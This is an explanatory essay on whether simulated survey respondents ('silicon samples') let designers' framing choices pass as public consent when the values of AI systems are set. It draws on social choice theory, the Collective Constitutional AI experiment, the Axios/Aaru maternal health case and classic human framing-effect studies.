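# Whether simulated survey respondents pass off framing choices as public consent for AI values

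## How simulated respondents could help set the values of AI systems

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, by training it further to answer helpfully, refuse some requests and take a certain tone on contested subjects. This training requires value judgements, such as how cautious the assistant should be or what it should do when honesty and kindness conflict. Developers have mostly made these judgements themselves, but some researchers want the public to have a say.

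Asking the public takes time and money, but a language model can answer as almost anyone, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a student in Lagos. If a thousand such characters answer one question, the results look like an opinion poll. A *silicon sample* is a set of these answers used in place of human ones, and a *persona* is the description of each person the model plays. The dispute is about using silicon samples to help decide the values of an AI system. The *designer*, who writes the questions, builds the simulation and decides what to report, makes many choices, and the worry is that these choices then pass for what the public wants.

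### Why ask the public at all

Developers mainly use two methods to give an assistant human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model uses it to criticise, revise and compare its own answers.

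Either often comes from very few people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the inventors of constitutional AI themselves called their first list of principles fairly ad hoc. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to borrow from social choice, the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. They expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and to produce better answers on matters of fact, since a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

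Others put the case in terms of authority. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that a company that writes the principles alone is asking everyone else to trust it with political decisions, and that citizens owe obedience only to a text they helped to draft. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about countries in *Living constitutions*. Using Denmark as their example, they argue that a country without its own constitution for a state-backed model ends up with the norms of the large foreign providers.

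The public's view is still hard to establish even with everybody's answers, because different ways of counting the same answers can produce different winners. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options: four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, C, and passes its votes on, after which A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

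RLHF already contains a rule of this sort. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the proof that a reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda score if it has unlimited comparisons and is free to assign any score to any answer. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favors broadly tolerable answers over those that some people love and others detest. Where people really disagree, RLHF is closer to an election under a voting rule that nobody discussed than to the measurement a developer may take it for.

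### How a designer makes a silicon sample

Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University introduced the term "silicon sampling" in 2023, in work with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They started from a difficulty. A model trained on internet text has absorbed the opinions of a great many people, but not in the proportions in which those people make up a country, so its unprompted answers reflect a mix of writers that no survey researcher would accept. Their remedy was to take the mix from somewhere else:

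P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B

V is an answer, such as a vote, and B is a personal background. The model supplies P(V | B), the chance of each answer given the background. A good human survey supplies P(B), the share of the population with that background. The accuracy of their product then depends on the model, because even a perfect mix of personas does not help if the model is wrong about what people of a given background think.

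In practice the work goes like this.

1. The designer chooses the personas. They may copy the recorded traits of real survey participants, draw on census data, or come from a language model's invention.
2. The designer writes the prompt, which turns each persona into text. Argyle's team used short first-person backstories covering such things as race, age, party and church attendance.
3. The designer adds the question and, usually, a fixed list of answers.
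4. The model answers. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the designer can either record those probabilities or let the program draw one answer at random, in which case a second run may come out differently.
5. The designer weights and counts. If the sample has too few older men, each of their answers counts for more, and the weighted shares become the result.

A *configuration* is one full set of technical choices, covering the model, its settings, the detail of the personas, the prompt and the answer format.

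Argyle's team tested the idea on voting. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and recorded how it would complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". For 2012 the model put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote at 39.1%, against 40.4% among the human participants. For Donald Trump it gave 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. The match between each simulated vote and that of its human counterpart was also close, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, although it broke down for people who leaned to neither party. (Cummins has since re-analysed this work to see how far the match depends on the configuration.)

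These numbers are encouraging, but they come from an easy test. American presidential elections are among the most written-about choices in the world, and party membership, which was in the prompt, predicts most votes by itself. Many people have no settled view on how an AI assistant should treat a dangerous question, and the training text contains far less about it. The team wanted evidence of accuracy for each new topic, and one modest use it proposed was trying out question wordings before surveying real people. The method has since been applied to very different subjects. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), for instance, applies it to cultural taste as a further test of its limits.

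### Where simulated people can enter

A simulated public could take part at several points between a blank page and a finished assistant.

Simulated respondents could draft the principles for an AI system. In *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, a 2023 sketch written in response to OpenAI's call for ideas on steering AI democratically, a GPT model lists demographic and political groups, picks what it takes to be the five most common and writes an AI constitution for each. It then plays both sides of a debate between millennials and women and merges their constitutions. It does the same for conservatives and liberals, then merges the two results. The fifth group, environmentalists, is not included in the debates. The sketch uses the groups as placeholders for individual voters and acknowledges that the model did little more than pool ideas.

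A more careful approach takes its views from real people and automates the editing. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reasons human annotators gave for preferring one answer to another, and from what survey participants wrote about how AI should behave in general. A model rewrites these remarks as principles, a clustering program groups the similar ones, and the model summarises each group. For the general principles, the final selection favours those nearest the centre of the collection, as a rough proxy for consensus. Bell and colleagues present the method as a way to find candidate principles, which public deliberation and voting both need as a starting point.

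Simulated people can also supply the preference data that developers use to train a model. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *PERSONA*, a testbed built from 1,586 synthetic personas. They sampled traits from the individual records of a US Census Bureau survey, discarded combinations that GPT-4 found inconsistent, added personality scores, and had GPT-4 write the more open-ended biographical details. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, and dropped the very short ones and those that GPT-4 judged uncontroversial, which left 3,868 of 8,011. For each persona and question, GPT-4 wrote an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to suit the persona's values. The rewrite counted as the preferred answer. With 200 pairs per persona, this produced 317,200 feedback pairs.

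So the "preference" in each pair is an assumption. Castricato's team tested it by having GPT-4 play the persona and compare the two answers. GPT-4 chose the rewrite 96% of the time, but it had also written both answers. The team then recruited 80 people online to imitate 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices agreed with theirs at a kappa of mostly 0.6 to 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that people and models have similar ideas of how such a character would choose. It doesn't show whether real people who fit the description would choose that way, since none took part as themselves. That may not matter much for a testbed, which is meant to let researchers compare training methods against the same stable pattern of disagreement, but it would matter a great deal if someone read the 317,200 pairs as American opinion.

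*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, is based more firmly on human answers. It draws on 2,000 respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries, from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds face-to-face interviews from 92 countries. Language models turned each respondent's profile and actual answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that does not, producing about 500,000 items. To test how much national signal survived the conversion, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a respondent's country from five options. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the synthetic material, compared with 20% by chance, so most of the signal remained. However, the respondents never saw the dilemmas. If someone told an interviewer that children should learn obedience,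 the dataset assigns them a preferred reply to a situation that a model made up.

Some AI-generated feedback does not involve a simulated public. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts constitutional AI among the uses of synthetic data in alignment because the model judges its own answers. The model judges them against a text that people wrote, without simulating any person.

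A third way simulated respondents could help set the values of AI systems is by voting. At Google DeepMind, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to stand in for particular members of a small group. In the human version of the task, three to five people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, a mediating model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. A digital representative writes a missing person's contribution. Jarrett and colleagues define a representative as good if the group ends up with an outcome worth as much to its members as the one they would have reached with the real person present, even if the representative doesn't reproduce that person's words. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it doesn't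 test whether the absent member authorised the stand-in. The questions were about British politics, but the same method could be used to vote on the clauses of an AI system's constitution.

Finally, simulated people can test a finished model. The personas of PERSONA can grade a new assistant's answers as easily as they graded GPT-4's. Before anyone relies on such grades, it would help to know how well the underlying model represents people. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), sets out a way to measure this. A digital twin is usually a persona built from one identifiable person's recorded data, but CIP also uses the phrase for groups. The tester gives a model a demographic profile and some of the group's real answers, for example that 70% of young urban American women found an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. The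 model must then predict the same group's answers to a question it has not seen, such as one about emotional bonds with chatbots, giving a percentage for every answer option. The tester scores the prediction against the real distribution.

Those real answers come from Global Dialogues, CIP's regular consultations with people in over 70 countries, which CIP's research director Zarinah Agnew describes as the ground truth for the exercise. Asking for a whole distribution is useful because otherwise a model that always named the majority view would look accurate while leaving out every minority view. The framework is a pilot, and CIP hopes that models which pass will let institutions look for points of consensus "without hallucinating public support". Models that fail could lead institutions to see public support that doesn't exist.

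### What asking real people involved

The obvious comparison is an experiment that put the question to actual members of the public, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). CIP and Anthropic recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The invitation was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

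The researchers did a good deal of work to turn those votes into a constitution. They had seeded the discussion with 21 statements of their own. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that training could not meet, and reworded some statements so that they could keep them, which left 275. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Each statement then received a "group-aware consensus" score, which is the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff to get a particular number of ideas, rather than deriving it from a theory of consensus. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until the public one had 95 too, to make the two comparable in training.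 They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Huang and colleagues list these decisions as threats to the claim that the result represents the public. They also trained two models that differed only in the constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, Anthropic had agreed to a small, experimental version of Claude based on the outcome. Designers made choices at every stage of even this process, but a thousand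 people knew they were helping to write rules for an AI system and could propose a rule that no researcher had thought of.

No developer appears to have adopted values for an AI system on simulated opinion alone. According to Beltoft and colleagues, writing in November 2026, most work on constitutional AI still treats the constitution as something developers write once and fix at training time. Their proposal calls for continuing public participation and uses simulated citizens only to test the procedure against sabotage. In those tests, the constitution stayed stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as citizens acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The dispute over silicon samples therefore concerns a proposed or partial use, which makes it less urgent than some of the language around it suggests, although all the necessary tools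 already exist.

### One rule, two wordings

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is put, when its substance stays the same. The *response format* is the set of answer options, including their order, labels and scale. Ordinary surveys have both, and so do silicon samples, which also have a configuration. An invented example shows how much these choices can affect the results.

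A company is considering a new rule that would let its assistant withhold information that could help someone cause serious physical harm, even if the user gives an innocent reason for asking. The company will adopt the rule if more than 50% of the public supports it. It has no time for a poll, so it builds a silicon sample of 1,000 personas matched to the adult population and tries two versions of the question.

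The "allow" version is "Should the company allow the assistant to withhold such information?", and a yes counts as support for the rule. The "forbid" version replaces "allow" with "forbid", so a no counts as support. The company allows whatever it does not forbid, so a persona that answers yes to one version should answer no to the other, and measured support should be the same for both.

Suppose 47% say yes to the "allow" version and 56% say no to the "forbid" version. The company would drop the rule after the first result and adopt it after the second. The response format could also change the outcome. If the company added "not sure" to the "forbid" version and 7% of all personas switched to it from "no", support for the rule would fall from 56% to 49% of all answers, and the rule would fail. Whichever version the company runs, it can announce that it consulted a representative sample of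 1,000 and followed the result.

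## The charge that simulation hides the designer's choices behind an apparent public

The company would have had some of its freedom in wording the question even if it had surveyed real people. Anyone who bases an AI system's values on society's views has to make several choices before collecting any answers, and the case against silicon samples starts with those choices.

### What a designer decides before anyone answers

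Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these decisions into three kinds. *Standing* is whose values count, *measurement* is how the designer finds out what those values are, and *aggregation* is how the designer combines them into one view that the system can act on. The "allow" and "forbid" wordings are a problem of measurement, and the election in which 23 voters produced three different winners was a problem of aggregation.

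Baum argues that a designer cannot leave all these choices to the public or to the AI, because a process can revise its rules only by using the rules it started with. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a consultation about whom to consult already has a list of participants, and an AI that works out what society wants uses a method that somebody gave it.

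Baum argues that people don't hold one consistent set of values, so different methods of measuring values can give different results. The main evidence is a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, at which a later gain is worth more than a present one, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the studies' procedures. A smaller example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car trained on her driving will speed, while one trained on her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy, and either could be said to follow her values.

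Baum also discusses measurement by proxy, in which one party answers for another, as when a voter who can't attend gives their vote to a trusted associate. The paper recommends it for people who can't be surveyed, such as future generations. Baum wrote before language models could simulate survey respondents, but a silicon sample is also a kind of proxy. However, the people it represents could be surveyed, and the designer chooses the proxy for them.

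Public input still has some value. Baum concludes that consulting society can reduce how far designers impose their own views but cannot eliminate it, so designers still need to justify their decisions on standing, measurement and aggregation separately.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that when a developer consults the public to avoid making moral commitments, those commitments move, "often opaquely", into learned models or loosely defined procedures where nobody has to state them. Their running example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the wartime photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. Even after the system has listed the considerations for and against each option, the result depends on how it combines them. If it counts the favourable ones, keeping the picture wins two to one.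 If it looks only at the most decisive consideration for each option, the two tie. If any unfavourable consideration works as a veto, neither option may be permissible. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell which rule produced it.

That example is about weighing considerations inside a machine, but Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining the views of many people raises the same difficulty. They ask developers to make their assumptions explicit and open to challenge and revision, not to stop combining views. A well-documented silicon sample could at least partly meet that standard.

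Neither paper's argument depends on the designer having bad intentions. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) considers a designer who does, much as a security researcher looks for ways to break a system. It uses a deliberately broad definition of manipulation, which covers any action that changes society's aggregate values so that the outcome suits whoever took the action, including harmless cases such as teaching ethics. Some crude methods are filling a questionnaire with loaded phrases, leaving out the options that might win, and giving standing only to allies.

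A cleverer designer would list all the ethically defensible methods, guess which one will deliver the preferred outcome, and choose that. This is much harder to catch, because a reviewer who examines the method will find nothing wrong with it, only with the reason for choosing it. Baum compares the product to a sham election, which gives an authoritarian ruler a "veneer of legitimacy". Baum also says that the few AI systems of this kind are mostly research projects, so the warning is about systems that may be built later.

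### The charge in full

For silicon samples, the accusation is *laundering*, which means presenting a result shaped by the designer's choices as the will of the public, thereby hiding its origin. The designer may be entirely sincere in doing this.

1. Nobody can establish what the public wants from an AI system without first deciding whose views count, how to find them out and how to combine them.
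2. Several sets of decisions are defensible, and they can lead to different results.
3. A silicon sample requires further decisions, about the configuration, and these can change the result too.
4. The result reaches its audience as a statement about the public, such as "56% of adults support the rule", with few of the decisions attached.
5. No member of the public took part, so nobody on the answering side could object to the question.
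6. A developer who adopts a value because of such a result may therefore be following the designer while crediting the public.

The first two premises apply to human surveys as much as to simulated ones. Three other claims count against simulation in particular, and critics often conflate them. *Compounding* is the claim that simulation adds distortion of its own, which varies with the designer's choices. *Concealment* is the claim that it hides where the result came from. *No pushback* is the claim that it removes the people who could have objected to the question.

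Each of these problems can occur without the others. A team could publish every prompt and every run and still get results that swing from one prompt to the next, which would be compounding without concealment. Concealment alone would occur if a simulator matched human answers perfectly but its owner reported the output as a poll. An accurate, clearly labeled simulation would avoid both problems but still give nobody the chance to object.

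People often object in ordinary surveys by skipping questions, saying they don't know, or hanging up. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, a report on the polling industry, quotes the co-founder of a research start-up that uses AI voices to interview real people, some of whom reply, with an expletive, that they don't want to talk to a chatbot. The start-up learned of this opinion about AI only because it was interviewing real people.

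Most academic work finds that language models give too few "don't know" responses, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. The usual way of testing a simulation can also remove these responses from the human data. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) dropped "Don't know" and "Refused" from the human data before comparing it with the simulated answers, and left an option to abstain for future work. This was reasonable, since the models could choose only from the substantive options. But a simulation could then score perfectly on a question even if a third of the public had refused to answer it.

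Adding a "don't know" option would fix only part of this. How often a persona picks it depends on the configuration, so the designer would also be setting the refusal rate. The option also gives nobody a way to complain about the result. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) calls for communities to be able to see, contest and correct how such systems represent them, which requires real people however good the model is.

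### Separating the error from the public

A little notation makes the compounding claim precise. Let w be the wording of a question, including its response format, and let c be the configuration. H(w) is the result that a survey of real people would give under that wording, and S(w,c) is the simulated result. Then

S(w,c) = H(w) + e(w,c)

where e(w,c) is the error, the gap between what the simulation produced and what people would have answered to the same question. H depends on w because human answers also shift with wording. The notation therefore doesn't assume a pure public opinion that exists apart from any question.

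Suppose e were always +3 points. The simulation would be biased, but the designer could not exploit the bias, because it would be there whichever wording or configuration they picked. Compounding means that e changes with w or c. If the designer changes the wording and keeps the configuration, the result moves by

S(w₁,c) − S(w₂,c) = [H(w₁) − H(w₂)] + [e(w₁,c) − e(w₂,c)]

The first bracket is the human framing effect and the second is what simulation adds to it. If the designer keeps the wording and changes the configuration, the result moves by

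S(w,c₁) − S(w,c₂) = e(w,c₁) − e(w,c₂)

H cancels out, so whatever a designer gains by switching models or rewriting the personas comes only from a change in the error and doesn't depend on any fact about the public. Experiments are needed to measure how large such changes are.

The company's simulation gave 47% under "allow" and 56% under "forbid". If real people would have given 49% and 54%, then e is −2 points for "allow" and +2 for "forbid", and the simulation widens the gap between the wordings from 5 points to 9.

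The error can also shrink the gap between the two wordings. If the personas had given 51% and 52%, e would be +2 and −2, and the gap would fall to one point. This still counts as compounding because e varies with the wording, although here it offsets the human framing effect. The designer would have less to gain from choosing the wording. An honest designer would also be misled, since both simulated results are above 50% while the human results fall on either side of it. The company would conclude that the public had a settled view when the outcome depends on the wording.

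The designer sees only S. Without some human answers to the same question, nobody, including the people who built the simulation, can tell how much of S is H and how much is e. So the origin of a result can be hidden even when everyone involved is candid.

### Axios and Aaru

The best-known case of simulated opinion passing for real opinion concerns maternal health. On 19 March 2026 the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, an Arkansas think tank. The centre was launching a campaign to halve the US maternal death rate in five years. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited new findings on whom Americans trust from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates populations with AI. No people had answered Aaru's questions, and Key recounts that the story did not mention this at first.

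Axios later added an editor's note that the story "has been updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm". Axios now includes that description next to the company's name, but still writes in the same sentence that the findings "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses".

The numbers behind that sentence come from Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. The word "majority" depends on a margin of less than three points, and a change of wording might easily shift the results by more than that. The document doesn't include the question wording, prompt or model name. Heartland Forward presents doctors and nurses as trusted messengers on maternal health, whereas Axios wrote of people trusting their own doctors. Without the question, a reader can't tell which of the two the personas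 were answering.

Heartland Forward calls the exercise a poll and the personas respondents. It reports that nearly 60% of them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. Personas have no pregnancies or relatives, so this figure is a model's estimate of how common the experience is, presented as testimony. Heartland Forward says in a closing note that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals using real demographic and behavioural data, and that this approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to factors such as bias. This amounts to claiming that e is close to zero, but the document includes no human answers to support the claim.

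Heartland Forward's press release (2026) presented the results under the heading "A Clear National Mandate" and mentioned simulation only in a closing paragraph about the research. Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the think tank's figure that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, without mentioning Aaru or simulation.

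The sponsor did disclose the method, but later texts repeated the numbers without the disclosure. A label at the end of a document is not enough, because journalists and readers take the figure and leave out the label. The label has to be in the same sentence as the figure, and the verb has to show that the result is a prediction, as in "a simulation predicts that a majority would say they trust their doctors." 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, responded to the case by refusing to include any survey with AI-generated respondents. It argued that simulations infer what people would probably say instead of asking them what they think. It added that a company learns nothing more about the public by generating 50,000 synthetic respondents instead of 500, since they are all draws from the same model.

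Someone who needs a finding to carry authority also has a motive to leave out the word "simulated" if it would weaken that authority. Jon Nash, whose company builds synthetic respondents for canvassers, told Key that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, because it lacks credibility.

The case is good evidence of concealment but no evidence of compounding. Aaru's numbers may have been right. In July the same campaign commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that 77% thought maternal health in America needed to improve and that 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The questions were different, so the poll can't be used to grade the simulation, but it gives no reason to think the simulated results were badly wrong. The human poll also left its sponsor some choice, since the 77% rose to 86% after voters heard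 some facts about maternal deaths.

The case is also not directly about the values of AI systems, since nobody asked the personas how an assistant should behave and no developer acted on the answers. The nearest link is another Heartland Forward poll, on AI readiness and adoption, whose release carries a note about Aaru. But using AI is a different subject from deciding what it should value. The stakes also differ. Heartland Forward wanted support for a programme that legislators and employers would still have to accept or reject. A developer that trained an assistant on a simulated majority would already have made the decision, and users would encounter the result, perhaps without knowing there had been a survey.

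### Prediction and measurement

Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht used the Aaru story to attack the whole practice in a New York Times essay of 6 April 2026, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*. They begin with the purpose of polls. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that people carry pictures in their heads of a society they cannot see whole. Weatherby and Recht think that polls, for all their faults, help to correct these pictures, but only if they summarise what actual people believe at the time. A model trained on the past may predict people's answers well, but Weatherby and Recht argue that prediction is not the purpose of a poll.

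Weatherby and Recht admit that human polls also involve modelling. If a sample is 80% Republican, the pollster reweights it to match what the pollster believes the country looks like. In 2016 Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data from an election poll, and their results differed by up to five points, more than the usual margin for sampling error. Weatherby and Recht argue that silicon sampling makes this worse because it removes the human answers that constrained the pollster's assumptions, and that the further the method gets from people, the more it becomes "a mirror of the pollster's beliefs".

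The distinction between predicting and measuring supports the charge of concealment, because publishing a forecast as a measurement misleads readers even if the forecast is correct. The distinction does not establish the stronger claim that a simulation mirrors the pollster's beliefs. For that to be true, e would have to move towards what the pollster already thinks. This could easily happen if a designer keeps adjusting the configuration until the result looks plausible, but a model can also be wrong in a direction that its designer finds surprising or unwelcome.

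The essay supports the claim with one study that had not yet been peer reviewed. It also mentions that Aaru's simulation of the 2024 presidential election had Kamala Harris winning narrowly, but this is weak evidence. Silver Bulletin notes that Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance on 2 November, when Silver Bulletin's own forecast, which used human polls, gave her 48.2%.

Recht (2026) has since conceded more to the other side in an October post, *Frontiers in Making up People*, which calls language models excellent at prediction and says the academic disagreement is over measurement and interpretation. Recht still worries that researchers with a simulator "can create whichever publics they imagine". But Recht also writes that there is still no satisfactory account of what it means to measure public opinion, and that pollsters could probably forecast elections from their own models without interviewing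 anybody. Both admissions weaken the distinction between a poll and a simulation. If modelling choices can move a human poll by five points, critics of silicon samples have to show that simulation gives the designer more influence over the result than that, or makes the influence harder to detect.

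## The reply that human surveys depend on framing just as much

Defenders of silicon samples can answer that pollsters have always been able to change a result by changing the question. If changing a verb can turn a minority into a majority among real people, then surveying people instead of personas does not remove the problem, and critics are holding simulation to a standard that no survey meets. Most of the evidence for this *parity reply* comes from research on human respondents that began decades before language models.

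### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known experiment resembles the company's choice between "allow" and "forbid". In 1941 Donald Rugg reported splitting a sample of Americans at random. Interviewers asked one half, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" They asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Because chance alone decided who heard which version, the two halves should have held much the same views. Yet 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them, according to Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*

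Those percentages leave out people without an opinion. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues) includes them in the total and gives the figures as 62% and 46%. A ban therefore had majority support among Americans with an opinion, but not among everyone in the sample, so a researcher who wanted to report a majority for the ban could do so by leaving out the undecided.

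Later experiments repeated the comparison on other subjects. The political scientist Larry Bartels describes three that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran in the 1970s (Bartels 2003, in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*). Frankovic adds two from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study.

| Subject | Would not allow | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, published 1941 | 75% | 54% |
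| A speech by a communist, mid-1970s | 44–48% | about half as many |
| Marriage between blacks and whites, 1989 | 32% | 19% |
| A speech by an admitted communist, 1989 | 35% | 34% |

In the 1970s, question wording shifted answers about a communist's speech by more than 20 points, and by 1989 that gap had almost disappeared. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, says double-digit differences are the exception. But Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment with 36 groups, mostly students and online volunteers, and found the effect in 35 of them. On a standard measure, the effect was about three times as large as in Rugg's experiment.

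Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, is that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic suggests that "allow" may imply approval, and that people without strong views will endorse neither verb. If so, the two questions mean slightly different things to respondents, even though they have the same practical consequence. The same could be true of almost any pair of wordings that a designer considers equivalent.

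Wording effects can also depend on the culture. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether someone should be "allowed to speak" against religion, and 65.8% said yes. When they changed this to "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the test with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. Silber and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only where people value freedom especially highly.

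### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman produced a much larger reversal without changing any of the facts. They asked university students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option.

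Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, and that the wording determines whether an outcome looks like a gain or a loss. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Klein and colleagues found it in 31 of their 36 groups, with an effect about half the original size.

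Framing sometimes leads people into mistakes that a careful designer could correct. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people made two choices side by side, one about winning money and one about losing it. Most people (73%) picked a pair of choices that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the pair that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When a new group of 86 people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

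No such comparison settles the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman say that people would like their preferences not to depend on the frame, but often don't know which preference to give up when they discover a conflict. Many questions about an AI system's values are probably like this. A refusal to explain a dangerous procedure can be described as protecting strangers or as treating an innocent user like a suspect. Both descriptions can be accurate, and no arithmetic shows which one the question should use.

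### Whether there is an opinion behind the answer

These experiments are consistent with people having real opinions that the questions capture badly. The parity reply is stronger if people often have no such opinions. Political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed something close to this in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argue that most people don't have opinions as specific as survey questions, but are in two minds about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads.

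An invented case shows how far this could move a poll. Suppose everyone has the same ten thoughts about the company's rule on dangerous information, six in favour and four against. Each person answers from whichever three come to mind and goes with the majority. If every set of three is equally likely, 80 of the 120 possible sets contain at least two favourable thoughts, so a poll finds about 67% support. Now suppose the wording always brings to mind one of the four objections, such as that refusals treat adults like children. A person then supports the rule only if the other two thoughts are both favourable, which is true of 15 of the 36 possible pairs. Support falls to about 42%, even though everyone still has the same ten thoughts.

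If these people went through all ten thoughts and counted them equally, they would all support the rule. A frame-free opinion might therefore be what people would say after considering everything relevant. Bartels doubts that anyone could find this out. He discusses a 1950 study in which 36% of one half of an American sample said that the United States should let communist reporters work in the country. Interviewers first asked the other half whether a communist country should admit American reporters, and support for admitting communist reporters rose to 73%. Bartels suspects that most observers would prefer the higher figure because it reflects considerations of fairness. But a poll that raised another relevant point might be better still, and nobody can raise every relevant point or say which selection is best.

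Bartels concludes that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". They have real values and beliefs, but these don't determine a definite ranking of policies that a survey question could reveal. Bartels cites surveys from the mid-1980s in which only 20–25% of Americans said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". People's answers are hard to reconcile even on abortion, where they have had every chance to form a view. Of those who said in 1996 that the law should always leave abortion to the woman's own choice, 39% said a year later that they favoured a ban on certain late-term abortions.

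Wording can also determine what a government does. In 1997 opponents of affirmative action in Houston wanted a referendum on banning discrimination and "preferential treatment", and polls suggested that voters would approve it. The city council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring. The legal effect was the same, but 55% voted no.

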